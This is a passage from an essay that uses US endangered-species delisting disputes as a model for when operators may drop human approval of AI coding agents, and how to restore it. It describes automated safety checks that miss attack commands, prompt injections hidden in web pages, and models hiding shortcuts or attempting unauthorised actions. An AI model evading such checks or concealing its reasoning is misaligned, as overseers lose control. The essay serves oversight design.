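When oversight lapses by habit, nobody records what has changed, which uses the change covers or what evidence supports it. Nobody sets a condition for restoring the oversight either, because officially it never ended. The system is then like a species that stays on the endangered list while nobody enforces the ban on hunting it. A deliberate decision to drop an approval step may also be wrong, but other people can examine the reasons for it.

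### Three stages for a coding agent

An operator could deliberately loosen approval requirements in stages. The table is an inference from the evidence on withdrawal trials and approvals, not an existing standard.

| Stage | What people do | Evidence needed before starting it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | Agree to each action before it runs | None, but the operator should plant dangerous actions to learn how many the approvers catch |
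| Approval of risky actions | Agree only to actions that an automated check flags | The check catches at least as many planted dangers as the approvers do, and a withdrawal trial finds no serious rise in attempted misconduct |
| Review afterwards | Read a sample of the logs and undo mistakes | The cleared actions are reversible, and reviewers find and repair planted faults before they could do lasting harm |

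Anthropic took roughly this second step in August 2026, when it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

In the experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Keeping human approval as well as the check would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. An operator who wants to drop an approval step needs to measure how much the approvers add to the safeguards that will remain.

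The experiment has limits. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and the check might miss subtler ones more often. Apollo Research attacked the check with commands built to get past it, and the check still missed 7 percent of them after Anthropic had strengthened it.

A separate test used instructions hidden in web pages and files. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.4 percent. But the test repeated 72 scenarios ten times each, so the limit could be as high as about 4 percent. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

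An automated check may also make human approval more useful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous, and the check flags 89 of them along with 1 percent of the safe ones. People would then review about 1,090 actions instead of 100,000, and about one in twelve would be dangerous instead of one in a thousand. They would probably pay more attention. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take single actions. But nobody would see the 11 dangerous actions that the check misses.

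Moving to review afterwards requires a different kind of evidence, because a reviewer who learns the next morning that an agent deleted a database is too late to prevent it. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its public platform are irreversible. At that rate, people should still approve 800 of every 100,000 actions in advance, however good the agent's record.

Reviewing a sample also catches repeated faults much more reliably than single ones. If reviewers read a random 5 percent of actions, they have a 5 percent chance of seeing a fault that happens once, and about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of seeing at least one case of a fault that happens 60 times. The operator should therefore use this stage only for actions where the first 60 mistakes would be tolerable.

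### When a clearance expires

A developer can retrain a model and release it under the same name with different behavior, whereas a delisted stork's chicks are still storks. Training changes that would not look large in a list of updates can still matter a great deal. For example, Engels and Nanda removed two bad traits from Gemini by changing the answers to some small sets of training prompts, and Google's misplaced penalty led a model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

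Feng and colleagues propose that any change to an agent's technical specifications or surroundings that could alter its behaviour can invalidate its certificate. The table applies this idea to a clearance and adds changes in scale and users.

| Change | Why the old record may not apply | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training can alter conduct that nobody meant to alter | The behaviour record, in full or by comparison with the cleared version |
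| Tools | A new tool makes new kinds of harm possible | Tests of what the system does with that tool |
| Scale | Rare failures become more numerous, and attackers have more to gain | The limit on the failure rate, and tests against attack |
| Users | New people make different requests, some of them malicious | A period of approval with the new group |

A clearance should also have an end date, because the system's surroundings can change even if the system does not. *Listing Endangered and Threatened Species and Designating Critical Habitat* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2024) limits the "foreseeable future" to the period for which officials can make "reasonably reliable predictions" about threats and the species' response to them. An operator could choose the end date in the same way. A year might be reasonable for private test projects, but a few weeks might be too long for an assistant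 that reads public code. As with a CITES quota, the clearance should lapse on that date unless someone renews it.

One objection is that no system would stay cleared for long. Suppose clearance requires 300,000 clean tasks and the assistant does 10,000 a day, so each record takes 30 days to build. If the developer releases a new version every six weeks, the assistant is cleared for only 12 days out of 42. If it releases one every four weeks, the assistant is never cleared. Operators might then keep an old version with known faults to avoid losing its clearance, or abandon the procedure and let approval lapse out of habit.

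This is a good argument against restarting the whole record after every change. Feng and colleagues suggest a faster renewal for minor updates, and the EU's Code of Practice already lets developers do less for models similar to one they have fully assessed. But a small update can still change conduct a lot, as the Gemini results show. It is safer to require approval again for the new version's edits, give it the same kinds of tasks as the old one and compare how often each attempts something unauthorised. As in the withdrawal trial, about 78,000 edits from each version would usually be enough to detect a rise from 1 to 3 in 10,000. If the old version's edits are already on record, testing the new version takes only about eight days, and the assistant could be cleared for 34 days out of 42.

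The comparison would miss smaller increases, and these can add up. If each version misbehaves 7 percent more often than the last, ten updates almost double the rate, although no single comparison is likely to reveal a problem. CITES advises its members to measure a species' decline from as far back as the data allow. Operators should likewise compare each new version with the one originally cleared, and require a new full record once the total change is too large.

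## Disputed delistings of wolves and grizzly bears, and who decides

Someone has to grant a clearance, renew it and defend it against people who think it is a mistake. The Fish and Wildlife Service has had that role for more than twenty years with gray wolves and the grizzly bears around Yellowstone National Park. Both animals became far more numerous under the Endangered Species Act, yet courts have repeatedly overruled the Service when it tried to end their protection. The disputes are mostly about what officials had to show besides population growth, and who should make the final decision.

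### Wolves on and off the list

By the 1970s, people had killed off wolves in most of the lower 48 states (all but Alaska and Hawaii). In 1978 the Service listed wolves as threatened in Minnesota and endangered in the other 47 states. Their numbers then grew around the Great Lakes and in the northern Rocky Mountains. The table, drawn mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2022), shows later attempts to reduce their protection.

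| Rule | What the Service tried to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Downlist wolves across two large regions | Two courts struck it down, because the Service had judged whole regions by the wolves in part of them |
| 2007 | Delist the Great Lakes wolves as a separate population | A court struck it down in 2008 for ignoring ambiguities in the Act |
| 2009 | Delist the Great Lakes wolves again, without public comment | The Service admitted its error within three months |
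| 2009 | Delist wolves in most of the northern Rockies | A court struck it down in 2010, and Congress reinstated it in 2011 |
| 2011 | Delist the Great Lakes wolves a third time | A court struck it down in 2014, and an appeals court agreed in 2017 |
| 2012 | Delist Wyoming's wolves | An appeals court upheld it in 2017 |
| 2020 | Delist wolves in the rest of the lower 48 states | A court struck it down in February 2022 |

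The Service had a serious case for delisting wolves in 2020. It concluded that two large groups, in the Great Lakes and the northern Rockies, could sustain the species in the lower 48 states even though they occupied only a fraction of its old range. On appeal, the government argued that the Act exists to prevent extinction and does not require a species to return everywhere it once lived, according to Living with Wolves, a conservation group. Safari Club International's *SCI Applauds Executive Order* (2026) notes that the Service has sought to reduce wolf protection since 2003 under both Republican and Democratic presidents, and the Biden administration defended the Trump administration's rule in court.

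Conservation groups replied that the Act also protects a species in danger in "a significant portion of its range". Judge Jeffrey White agreed in 2022, finding that the Service had used two populations to justify delisting wolves nationwide, had not properly applied the significant-portion test, and had ignored the range that wolves had lost. The Service had also argued that the wolf listings were invalid because they no longer fitted the Act's definition of a species. White rejected this argument because it would have ended the wolves' protection without any examination of the threats to them.

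Part of this disagreement is about values. Biologists can estimate whether two populations will last, but they cannot determine how many parts of the country should have wolves. Officials, and then judges, make that choice when they interpret the word "significant."

Congress settled one dispute itself in April 2011, when it added a clause to a budget law that reinstated the delisting of wolves in the northern Rockies and barred courts from reviewing it. States there have allowed wolf hunting since, but the wolves have spread. *The future of wolf protections in the West* (Mott, 2026) reports that in 2024 the Service described a single connected population across six western states, with some wolves in Colorado. Fifteen years without a collapse suggest that the Service was right about the biology. They do not justify barring the courts, because the clause would have protected the decision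 even if the Service had been wrong.

### Wisconsin's three-day hunt

The nationwide delisting took effect on 4 January 2021. Wisconsin law required a wolf hunt whenever wolves lacked federal protection. The state's Department of Natural Resources had planned to wait until November, but a hunting group sued and a state court ordered a hunt that winter.

The department wanted a hunt that "neither increases nor decreases the state's wolf population". It set a quota of 119 wolves for state-licensed hunters and issued 2,380 permits, 20 for each wolf in the quota. Hunters could use dogs and snowmobiles and could hunt at night. Starting on 22 February, they killed 218 wolves in less than three days, 83 percent over the quota.

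The department could not have stopped such a fast hunt in time by watching the total. Hunters killed about three wolves an hour on average, and state law required 24 hours' notice before a closure. If the pace had been steady, officials would have had to announce the closure after about 46 deaths for the hunt to end near 119.

Treves, Santiago-Ávila and Putrevu (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of delisting wolves*, estimated how many wolves were left in April 2021. They started from the state's minimum count of 1,034 a year earlier and calculated

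*N*₂₀₂₁ = 1,034 × (1 + *r*) − 218 − *E*

where *r* is the growth expected under full protection and *E* is the number of extra deaths caused by delisting, apart from the legal hunt. To estimate *E*, they used records of about 500 wolves that had worn radio collars between 1979 and 2012. Collared wolves had died or vanished more often in periods when the government allowed more killing. The researchers attributed more than half of the extra deaths to "cryptic poaching", in which the killer hides the evidence.

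| Scenario | Growth, *r* | Extra deaths, *E* | Wolves left | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | +3.8% | 105 | 751 | 27% |
| Moderate | −2.2% | 98 | 695 | 33% |
| Low | −7.2% | None, because the growth rate already allows for them | 742 | 28% |

Nobody counted the extra deaths, so the estimate depends on whether people behaved in 2021 as they had in earlier periods. Without *E*, the first two scenarios give a fall of 17 to 23 percent from the hunt alone. Even if hunters had stopped at 119 wolves, the fall would have been 8 to 14 percent by the same arithmetic. These figures assume that every wolf shot would otherwise have survived the winter, which probably overstates the hunt's effect somewhat.

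The Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources defended its methods. Its spokesperson told Cushman (2021, *The Swelling Scientific Fallout From Wisconsin's Wolf Hunt*) that the population had changed within the expected range after hunts in 2012 and 2014. The state's estimate for the winter after the 2021 hunt was 972 wolves, about 14 percent lower than the year before. Treves and colleagues calculated a much larger fall, but the two figures are hard to compare because the wolves had bred between April 2021 and the state's next survey, and the department had switched from minimum counts to a statistical model.

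Later estimates are higher. According to Wisconsin Public Radio (2025), the state estimated about 1,000 wolves in 2023, before it revised its figures. WXPR (2026) reports estimates of 1,311 for 2024, 1,225 for 2025 and 1,162 for 2026, with a range of 1,026 to 1,307 for 2026. A state scientist called the population stable. Earlier state research had estimated that Wisconsin can support 1,242 wolves.

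The hunt therefore did not put Wisconsin's wolves in danger of disappearing, and Treves and colleagues may have overestimated how far the population fell. But the state's own figures show a decline after a hunt that was supposed to cause none. The later recovery is also poor evidence that the state's rules were adequate, because a state judge blocked the next hunt and federal protection returned in February 2022.

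The hunt also did damage that was less visible in the totals. It took place in the breeding season, and Wisconsin's Green Fire, a conservation group, estimated that 60 to 100 of the state's 245 known packs might lose all their pups that year. The law requires Wisconsin to consult the Ojibwe tribes about wolf hunts, and the tribes' treaty rights organisation expressed "extreme disappointment" with the rushed planning.

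Treves and colleagues recommended independent review of the science behind hunting quotas and a slower transfer of authority to the states. They had a stake in the argument too, because they hoped to influence Wisconsin's next quota and chose a journal that promised to publish quickly. Their recommendations are persuasive even if the state's numbers are right, because a hunt that exceeds its quota by 83 percent needs better controls regardless of how much poaching occurred.

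### The wolf dispute in 2026

Conservation groups petitioned in 2021 to restore protection to wolves in the northern Rockies, citing new state laws that encouraged more killing. The Service refused in 2024, reasoning that those wolves had become part of the larger western population, which did not face enough threats to need listing. In August 2025 Judge Donald Molloy ruled that the refusal was unlawful and warned of a "political yo-yo process" (Deseret News, 2025).

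In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to pass a bill to delist gray wolves. The bill would also block courts from reviewing the delisting, according to Humane World Action Fund (2026), a campaign group. Senator Cory Booker stopped the Senate version in August 2026 when Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin tried to pass it by unanimous consent (Stevenson, 2026, *Senate Dem blocks Republican bill to delist gray wolf*).

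On 4 September President Trump signed an order to help cattle ranchers. It gave the Interior Secretary 90 days, until about 3 December, to determine whether gray wolves and Mexican wolves had met the criteria for delisting or downlisting. CP24's *Trump again seeks to remove protections for wolves* (2026) gives estimates of about 7,600 gray wolves in the lower 48 states but only 317 Mexican wolves, a separately protected subspecies.

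Under factor D, officials have to judge whether state rules would protect wolves well enough after delisting. But if they find that the wolves have recovered, the order tells them to urge states to loosen their standards for killing wolves. This would weaken the state protections just as wolves began to depend on them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also lists easier authorisation of lethal removal among the order's aims.

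The effect of delisting wolves would vary by state. It would change little in Oregon and Washington, which have their own rules against recreational wolf hunting, according to OPB's *Trump’s removal of wolf protections would change little in the Pacific Northwest* (2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the West, scheduled its hearing on White's and Molloy's rulings for 13 October in Missoula, Montana. It seems not to have ruled by early December, when White's decision was almost five years old.

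### Yellowstone's grizzlies

The Service listed grizzly bears in the lower 48 states as threatened in 1975, when perhaps 136 lived around Yellowstone. The Yellowstone population had grown to more than 500 by 2007, and the Service delisted it that year.

Opponents pointed to the whitebark pine, a mountain tree whose fatty seeds help many Yellowstone bears gain weight before winter. Beetles and a fungal disease were killing the trees, and warmer winters helped the beetles. When seeds are scarce, bears look for food at lower altitudes, where they meet more people and more bears die. The Service answered that grizzlies eat many things, that their numbers had grown despite some years with few seeds, and that managers would watch for problems and respond.

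A district court restored the bears' protection in 2009. In *Greater Yellowstone Coalition v. Servheen* (2011), the Ninth Circuit accepted that the rules replacing federal protection were adequate but rejected the Service's reasoning about the pine. The court found that surviving occasional bad years did not show that the bears could cope with a permanent loss of the trees, and that a promise of monitoring did not make up for the missing evidence. Government scientists concluded in 2013 that the bears were switching to other foods, and attributed the population's slower growth more to crowding than to the loss of pines. The Service may well have been right in 2007, before it had done the research to support its conclusion.

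The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service delisted Yellowstone's grizzly bears again in 2017, when there were about 700. Wyoming and Idaho planned to let hunters kill up to 23 the following autumn. A federal judge blocked the hunt two days before it was due to open and restored protection a few weeks later. The Ninth Circuit upheld most of that decision in *Crow Indian Tribe v. United States* (2020).

One reason was genetic. Yellowstone's grizzlies have been cut off from other grizzlies for about a century, and a closed population slowly loses genetic variety. The share lost in each generation is roughly 1/(2*N*ₑ), where *N*ₑ, the effective population size, is usually well below the number of animals because some never breed. Geneticists had estimated *N*ₑ at about 450, which implies a loss of only 0.1 percent per generation, so the Service could fairly say that inbreeding was no immediate danger.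 But the studies it cited also indicated that the population would need bears from elsewhere in the long run. An earlier plan had promised to bring some in if none arrived by 2020, and the Service had dropped that promise. The court wanted an enforceable commitment. Wildlife managers moved two bears to the Yellowstone area in 2024.

Another reason was that the Service had dropped a commitment to adjust population limits if the method of estimating bear numbers changed. It did so after the states objected, and the court found no scientific basis for the decision. Scientists expected to adopt a new method, which might give a higher figure for the same bears. Suppose the old method gives 700 and the new one 1,000, and the states have agreed to stop all hunting if the estimate falls below 600. Unless somebody raises that limit to about 860, the states could go on hunting until only 420 bears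 remained by the old method.

The court also required the Service to examine how delisting Yellowstone's bears would affect the grizzlies still on the list. Earlier courts had imposed a similar requirement for wolves.

Grizzlies remain listed as threatened. Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Proposes Rule to Allow More Killing of Grizzly Bears* (2026) counts just over 2,000 in four isolated areas of the northern Rockies. In July 2026 the administration proposed to keep the listing but let western states manage the bears. Dawson's *The Trump administration has a 'safety net'* (2026) reports that a senior official called the proposal a "safety net" in case delisting fails. A looser rule for a listed species can be a sensible intermediate stage, but officials who adopt one mainly because they expect to lose in court would be avoiding the objections.

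### What "premature" can mean

People who call a delisting premature may mean that the species was still in danger, that the replacement rules were weak, or that officials gave poor reasons for a decision that might have been right. The table lists these failures separately, with a possible AI counterpart for each.

| Failure | Wolves and bears | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The biology was not secure | Not established in either case, though opponents feared it when the whitebark pines were dying | The system misbehaves more once nobody has to approve its actions |
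| The replacement rules were weak | Wisconsin's quota, and the dropped promise to bring bears to Yellowstone | The automated check that replaces approval misses what people used to catch |
| The reasoning was defective although numbers were high | The 2020 rule, which used two wolf populations to justify delisting nationwide | An operator clears a system for all its uses because of a good record in two of them |

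A species still in danger needs more time under protection. If state rules are too weak, the state needs to rewrite them, and if the argument for delisting is defective, a few months of further analysis may be enough. Courts usually reverse a delisting because the reasoning was defective, so campaigners who cite a reversal as proof that the species had not recovered are claiming more than the judges found.

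The most obvious measure of premature delisting is how many recovered species officials put back on the list because the species declined again. That number was zero in 2019 and apparently still is, out of 84 delistings for recovery. If these were independent trials, the rule of three would put the true failure rate below about 3.6 percent. That would be a very good record, and it may mean officials have been too cautious.

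The count of zero relistings may also mislead, because it leaves out most of the ways a delisting could turn out badly. Many of the delistings are recent, and a long-lived species can take decades to decline. Courts restored protection for wolves and grizzlies, the most disputed cases, before anyone could see how they would do under years of state hunting. A species can also lose half its numbers without meeting the definition of threatened, and relisting it would require an agency to act against its own earlier judgement. A decision on the gray whale petition is overdue.

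### The cost of waiting too long

Some species have stayed on the endangered list long after the reasons for protecting them were gone. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum exaggerated this problem when he called the list a "Hotel California" that species enter and never leave, a remark reported in Public Domain's *Denial Of Gray Wolf Protections Violated Endangered Species Act, Judge Rules*. For example, the Service proposed delisting the bald eagle in 1999 but did not finish until 2007, when there were nearly 10,000 breeding pairs. It acted then partly because a Minnesota landowner, who could not develop land near an eagle's nest, had sued over the delay and won a court deadline.

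Other species should perhaps never have been listed. Botanists knew of only a few populations of Johnston's frankenia, a shrub of southern Texas, when the Service listed it in 1984. Later surveys found millions of plants. The Service proposed delisting the shrub in 2003 but didn't delist it until more than twelve years later.

The harm wolves do falls on relatively few people. Congressman Tom Tiffany of Wisconsin describes farmers losing livestock and families losing pets (*Tiffany Applauds White House's Action to Delist Gray Wolves*, Office of Congressman Tom Tiffany, 2026). *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* (Bolster and Aldhous, 2026) reports that wolves kill few cattle overall. Both can be true, since a loss too small to show up in national figures can still ruin one ranch's year. Public programmes compensate ranchers for livestock losses, with federal payments of up to 100 percent for confirmed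 kills, but ranchers cannot always find a carcass in time to confirm the cause.

Protection that never ends can also discourage cooperation. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael found in 2003 that North Carolina landowners with endangered woodpeckers nearby cut their timber earlier, apparently to keep the birds from settling there. Landowners have more reason to help a species if they expect restrictions to end when it recovers. Supporters of delisting similarly argue that people will tolerate wolves better if they can legally kill some. But Cushman reports that in Wisconsin, surveys found that attitudes to wolves did not improve after the state's first legal hunt in 2012.

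Similarly, an AI developer could have less incentive to spend money on improving its systems' behaviour if better behaviour never led to fewer safeguards.

### Who should clear an AI system

The wolf and bear cases suggest three rules for clearances. Each would slow a developer down, and developers have a reasonable reply to each.

The replacement safeguard should be working before the old one is removed. Wisconsin had a quota but could not close the hunt quickly enough to stay within it. Before dropping human approval, the operator of the coding assistant should run an automated check alongside it and confirm that the check can stop an action in time. Planning to add monitoring later would be like the Service's assurance that managers would respond if the pines died. If the operator changes monitors, it should run the old and new ones on the same logs and adjust its limits, as the court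 required for bear counts.

Running both costs money, but a month of overlap gives up only one twelfth of the first year's savings. A few days could be enough for a cheap, reversible task.

The party that benefits from a decision should not be the only one making it. The September order on wolves came from an administration trying to help ranchers, and the Service's director, Brian Nesvik, used to run the wildlife agency of Wyoming, a state that has long wanted control of its wolves and bears. His background also qualifies him, since state biologists do much of the counting and know the animals well. AI developers have an even greater advantage in expertise, because they hold the training records and logs and can run experiments that outsiders cannot. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other employee make the main deployment decisions.

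Insiders' expertise is a good reason for them to gather the evidence and propose the clearance, but a weaker reason for them to approve it, because knowing a system well does not remove the temptation to underestimate harm to other people. Outside judges have a different bias, since they may take the blame for an accident but get no credit for money saved. In the earlier example, where the loss was 99 times the saving, a reviewer who counted only a tenth of the saving would demand a risk below 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. An outside panel should therefore have to answer for needless refusals as well as bad approvals. Requiring a panel for every minor clearance would be excessive, so an operator could reserve panels for safeguards that prevent serious or irreversible harm to outsiders.

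Someone outside the operator should also be able to challenge the decision. Judges in the wolf cases asked whether the Service had considered the relevant factors and whether its conclusion followed from its evidence, under a standard that the 2022 order describes as "narrow". An outsider could review an AI clearance in the same way without knowing how to train a model. The 2020 wolf rule's main fault was that it drew a conclusion about the whole country from two regions, and a careful reader could find the same kind of fault in a clearance. The reviewer would need the operator's written reasons and enough of the underlying data to check them, if necessary under a duty of confidentiality.

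The best argument against this rule is that challenges could take too long. If one lasted as long as the wolf appeals, several generations of AI models would be replaced before it ended. Reviewers could instead have a fixed period, such as ten working days, and consider only whether the evidence supports the clearance. When the harm would be irreversible, the challenge must come before the safeguard is removed. A judge stopped the grizzly hunt before it opened, but White's ruling came almost a year after hunters had killed wolves in Wisconsin.

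Two exceptions would preserve most of the speed that developers need. An operator should be free to restore a safeguard immediately and without approval. It may also occasionally need to lift one quickly, for instance when a filter stops security staff from using a model to repair a system under attack. A temporary clearance could allow this and lapse after a few days unless the operator made the full case for lifting the safeguard, as an emergency listing lapses after 240 days. The right to challenge decisions should also cover refusals to lift a safeguard, since the bald eagle was finally delisted after a lawsuit by someone harmed by the delay.

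## Monitoring afterwards and the triggers for restoring protection

A decision to lift protection can survive every challenge and still be wrong, or become wrong when circumstances change. Somebody then has to notice the problem, decide it is serious enough to act on, and restore protection in time. American officials must monitor every species they delist for recovery, and federal guidance explains how to plan the monitoring. The Kirtland's warbler, which has declined by about a third since 2021, shows how hard it can be to act in time even when many people are watching.

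### What the federal guidance asks for

Congress added the monitoring requirement to the Endangered Species Act in 1988. It set a five-year minimum and told officials to make prompt use of emergency listing if a recovered species is at significant risk. The Act does not require a written plan, but in their guidance the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service expect one for nearly every species. Officials should have a full draft ready when they propose the delisting, so the public can comment on both. The monitoring is meant to catch a decline early enough to stop it without relisting the species.

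The guidance tells planners to concentrate on whatever would best reveal that the species has become more vulnerable:

- **Residual threats.** If a pollutant once harmed the species, the cheapest check may be to test the animals it eats.
- **Early signs of decline.** The guidance imagines a long-lived fish that matures late. Adults would stay numerous for years after the nursery habitat had deteriorated, so biologists would count two- and three-year-olds instead.
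- **Whether people keep their promises.** Piping plovers need protection from beachgoers and predators every year. After a delisting, one of the most important tasks would be to check that landowners still provide it.

Officials then compare the results with four possible outcomes.

| What the monitoring shows | What officials should do |
|---|---|
| The species remains secure | Stop at the end of the planned period |
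| It may be less secure than expected, but is not threatened or endangered | Extend the monitoring, and perhaps count more often or measure more things |
| Threats are causing a decline, and relisting may be warranted | Begin a formal review of the species' status as well |
| It is threatened or endangered again | Propose relisting promptly, or use an emergency listing if the risk is urgent |

A graded scale lets officials respond to a worrying count without first concluding that the delisting was a mistake. Each plan should describe what would trigger each response, but the triggers need not be numbers, because a population that has filled its habitat may raise fewer young without being in trouble. Without numbers, however, people can argue about what a bad count means when they should be acting on it. The agency that delisted the species also approves the conclusions, so it is judging its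 own earlier decision.

Funding is another weakness. Monitoring has no earmarked funds, and every plan must state that the agencies cannot commit money beyond the current fiscal year. A ten-year plan therefore depends on ten separate budgets and competes in each with species that are still in danger.

### The Kirtland's warbler since 2019

The Kirtland's warbler left the endangered list in November 2019. Observers count singing males and assume that each has a mate. The agencies that manage the bird's forests agreed to keep the population above its recovery goal of 1,000 pairs, and to discuss changing their plans if it fell below 1,300 pairs.

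The floor of 1,000 pairs came largely from estimates of how much nesting habitat foresters could supply. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service acknowledged in its delisting rule, *Endangered and Threatened Wildlife and Plants; Removing the Kirtland's Warbler* (2019), that the recovery plan did not clearly explain why reaching 1,000 pairs would reduce the risk of extinction. A drop to 990 pairs would not doom the species, which has recovered from a low of 167 singing males.

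Almost all the expert reviewers supported the delisting, though one would have preferred to downlist the bird first as a buffer. Several worried about the forests, because foresters pay for much of the replanting by selling mature jack pine, and the future market for it was uncertain. One reviewer pointed out that the agencies had promised to manage habitat only as funds allowed and could each leave the agreement at any time. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service replied that the agencies had kept up the work for decades through budget shortfalls, mostly without money tied to the Act.

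Reviewers also objected to having fewer full counts. When the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service delisted the warbler, it had a full count for every year from 1971 to 2013 but only one after that, from 2015. The 2021 census found 2,245 pairs, as the Service announced in its press release *Kirtland’s warbler census shows once-endangered songbird continues to thrive*. The next full census was in June 2025. Michigan DNR's *Kirtland’s Warbler Conservation Team addresses decline in songbird’s population* (2025) gave a total of 1,489 pairs before Ontario had reported. The final figure from the Kirtland’s Warbler Conservation Team (2025), a partnership of agencies and conservation groups, was 1,522, 32 percent lower than in 2021.

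The main cause seems to be a shortage of young forest. The warbler nests only among jack pines about 6 to 20 years old. Foresters began planting intensively in the late 1980s, and most of the land they manage for the bird now has trees aged 30 to 40. They had originally planned to harvest and replant each stand every 45 to 50 years, but Michigan DNR, the state's natural resources department, says these dense plantations cannot be sold for clear-cutting until they are at least 60. Foresters have therefore had too little saleable timber to cut and too little cleared land to replant. Audubon's *Inbreeding Poses Another Challenge to the Rebounding Kirtland’s Warbler* puts the shortage at almost 10,000 of the 30,000 acres the birds need. A hailstorm in 2023 also contributed by destroying half the jack pine seedlings at a nursery that was growing them for the state.

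The delisting probably did not cause the decline. The shortage of young forest had been building for about a decade by 2025, and the Act had never required Michigan to plant trees for the warbler. But the reviewers were right to worry about timber. The Service had answered them by citing the agencies' good record, most of which dated from before the planted stands were due for harvest.

### The survey that nobody could interpret

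Observers had seen signs of the decline two years before the 2025 census. Minutes in the Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team's *Summer Meeting Agenda* (2023) record a partial survey from June 2023. The Huron-Manistee National Forests had 1,011 singing males, about 9 percent fewer than in 2021. Michigan surveyed about half of its state land and found 460 males where there had been 493. Wisconsin had 19, down from 39.

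Bill Rapai, of a charity that supports the warbler, asked whether the drop was a cause for concern. Participants generally replied that it was too moderate to know whether it was real. This was a fair reading, since the state's sampling method was designed to detect a change of 20 percent. Chris Mensing, another participant, noted that a decline was to be expected because habitat had shrunk, and wanted the agencies to treat the shortage more urgently. By 2025 the count on national forest land in the northern Lower Peninsula was 597, down 41 percent from 2023.

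In 2023, the forest records were a much stronger warning than the bird counts. The agencies rightly acted before the population fell to 1,300. They now plan to cut some stands at 20 or 30 years old and start new forest in their place, selling the wood as mulch or fuel where they can. They still expect the decline to continue for several years, and Michigan DNR acknowledges that the population could drop below 1,000 pairs.

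There appears to have been no new census in 2026. The Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team's newsletter from early that year (2026) does not include a count. *Checking Up on Kirtland's Warblers in Michigan* (Bloom, 2026) dates the next census to 2029, but the Kirtland's Warbler Conservation Team's *Winter Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists census plans for 2027. Both could be right if the 2027 survey is partial, like the one in 2023.

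On the federal scale, the warbler seems to fit the second outcome, in which a species is less secure than expected but does not yet need relisting. Relisting would not help it quickly anyway, because the jack pines it depends on would still need time to grow.

### How early a trigger has to be

A reversal trigger is a result, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to restore protection or review its removal. To be useful, it has to leave enough time for the response to work. The necessary level follows from four quantities:

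- *F*, the floor below which the population should not fall
- *r*, the yearly rate of decline
- *L*, the response lag, in years
- *m*, the gap between counts, in years

A population that starts at *T* and declines steadily will number *T*e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. In the worst case, it drops below the trigger just after a count. Nobody finds out for *m* years, and the response takes another *L* years to work. By then the population is *T*e^(−*r*(*L* + *m*)). Setting this equal to *F* gives

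*T* = *F* × e^(*r*(*L* + *m*)).

For the warbler, *F* is 1,000 pairs. The fall from 2,245 to 1,522 in four years gives *r* = ln(2,245/1,522)/4 ≈ 0.097. At that rate, the population would fall from 1,300 to 1,000 in 2.7 years, but newly planted jack pine needs at least six years before warblers will nest in it. Even if foresters planted enough trees on the day the population reached 1,300, the population would fall to about 730 pairs before warblers could nest in them.

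The decline also seems to have accelerated. If the whole population had fallen by 8 percent by 2023, as the partial surveys suggest, *r* has been about 0.15 since then. The table gives the trigger needed at each rate, assuming a six-year response lag.

| Gap between counts | Trigger at the 2021–2025 average rate | Trigger at the faster rate since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None (continuous counting) | 1,790 pairs | 2,500 pairs |
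| Two years | 2,180 pairs | 3,390 pairs |
| Four years | 2,640 pairs | 4,600 pairs |

The highest census count on record is 2,383 singing males. With four years between counts, even the slower decline would require a trigger above that number, so every census to date would have set it off. A count every four years cannot reliably protect a floor of 1,000 pairs against a decline like this one. If the average rate of decline continued and nobody counted before June 2029, the population would fall below 1,300 in early 2027 and reach about 1,030 by the next census.

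The formula assumes a steady decline that stops as soon as the response takes effect. Real declines are less regular, and new forest may only slow this one. The calculation is still a useful check on a proposed trigger, because it shows whether the people who chose the trigger allowed enough time for the response to take effect.

Counting every two years instead of every four would lower the required trigger from 2,640 to 2,180. It would be better to monitor something that changes before the number of birds does. The agencies' 2015 conservation plan calls for about 3,830 acres of new habitat a year, so that some 36,000 acres are always usable. If foresters missed a whole year, the usable area would later be about a tenth too small, but only once the missing trees would have been six years old. A trigger based on acres planted would therefore give about six more years of warning than one based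 on bird counts.

Monitoring would also show whether a promise was being kept. All About Birds' *Kirtland's Warbler Delisted After 47 Years of Conservation Work* reported that Michigan intended to plant 1.8 million jack pine seedlings each year after the delisting. Anyone with the planting records could check this annually without surveying the birds.

### Watching an AI system after a clearance

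The operator of an AI system has a large advantage over the warbler's managers, because restoring a safeguard can take minutes. But the operator can easily lose that advantage by noticing a failure late or having no approvers ready. Suppose the coding assistant, cleared to edit files without approval, makes 10,000 edits a day, and a change in its surroundings suddenly makes one edit in 100 harmful. If the operator notices and restores approval within an hour, the assistant will have made about four harmful edits. If the failure begins just after a monthly review and goes unnoticed until the next one, and the operator then needs a week to find and train approvers, the assistant will have made about 3,700.

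For a problem that grows gradually, the formula works in reverse. Let *H* be the highest tolerable rate of misconduct and *g* the rate at which misconduct is growing. The trigger is then

*T* = *H* × e^(−*g*(*L* + *m*)).

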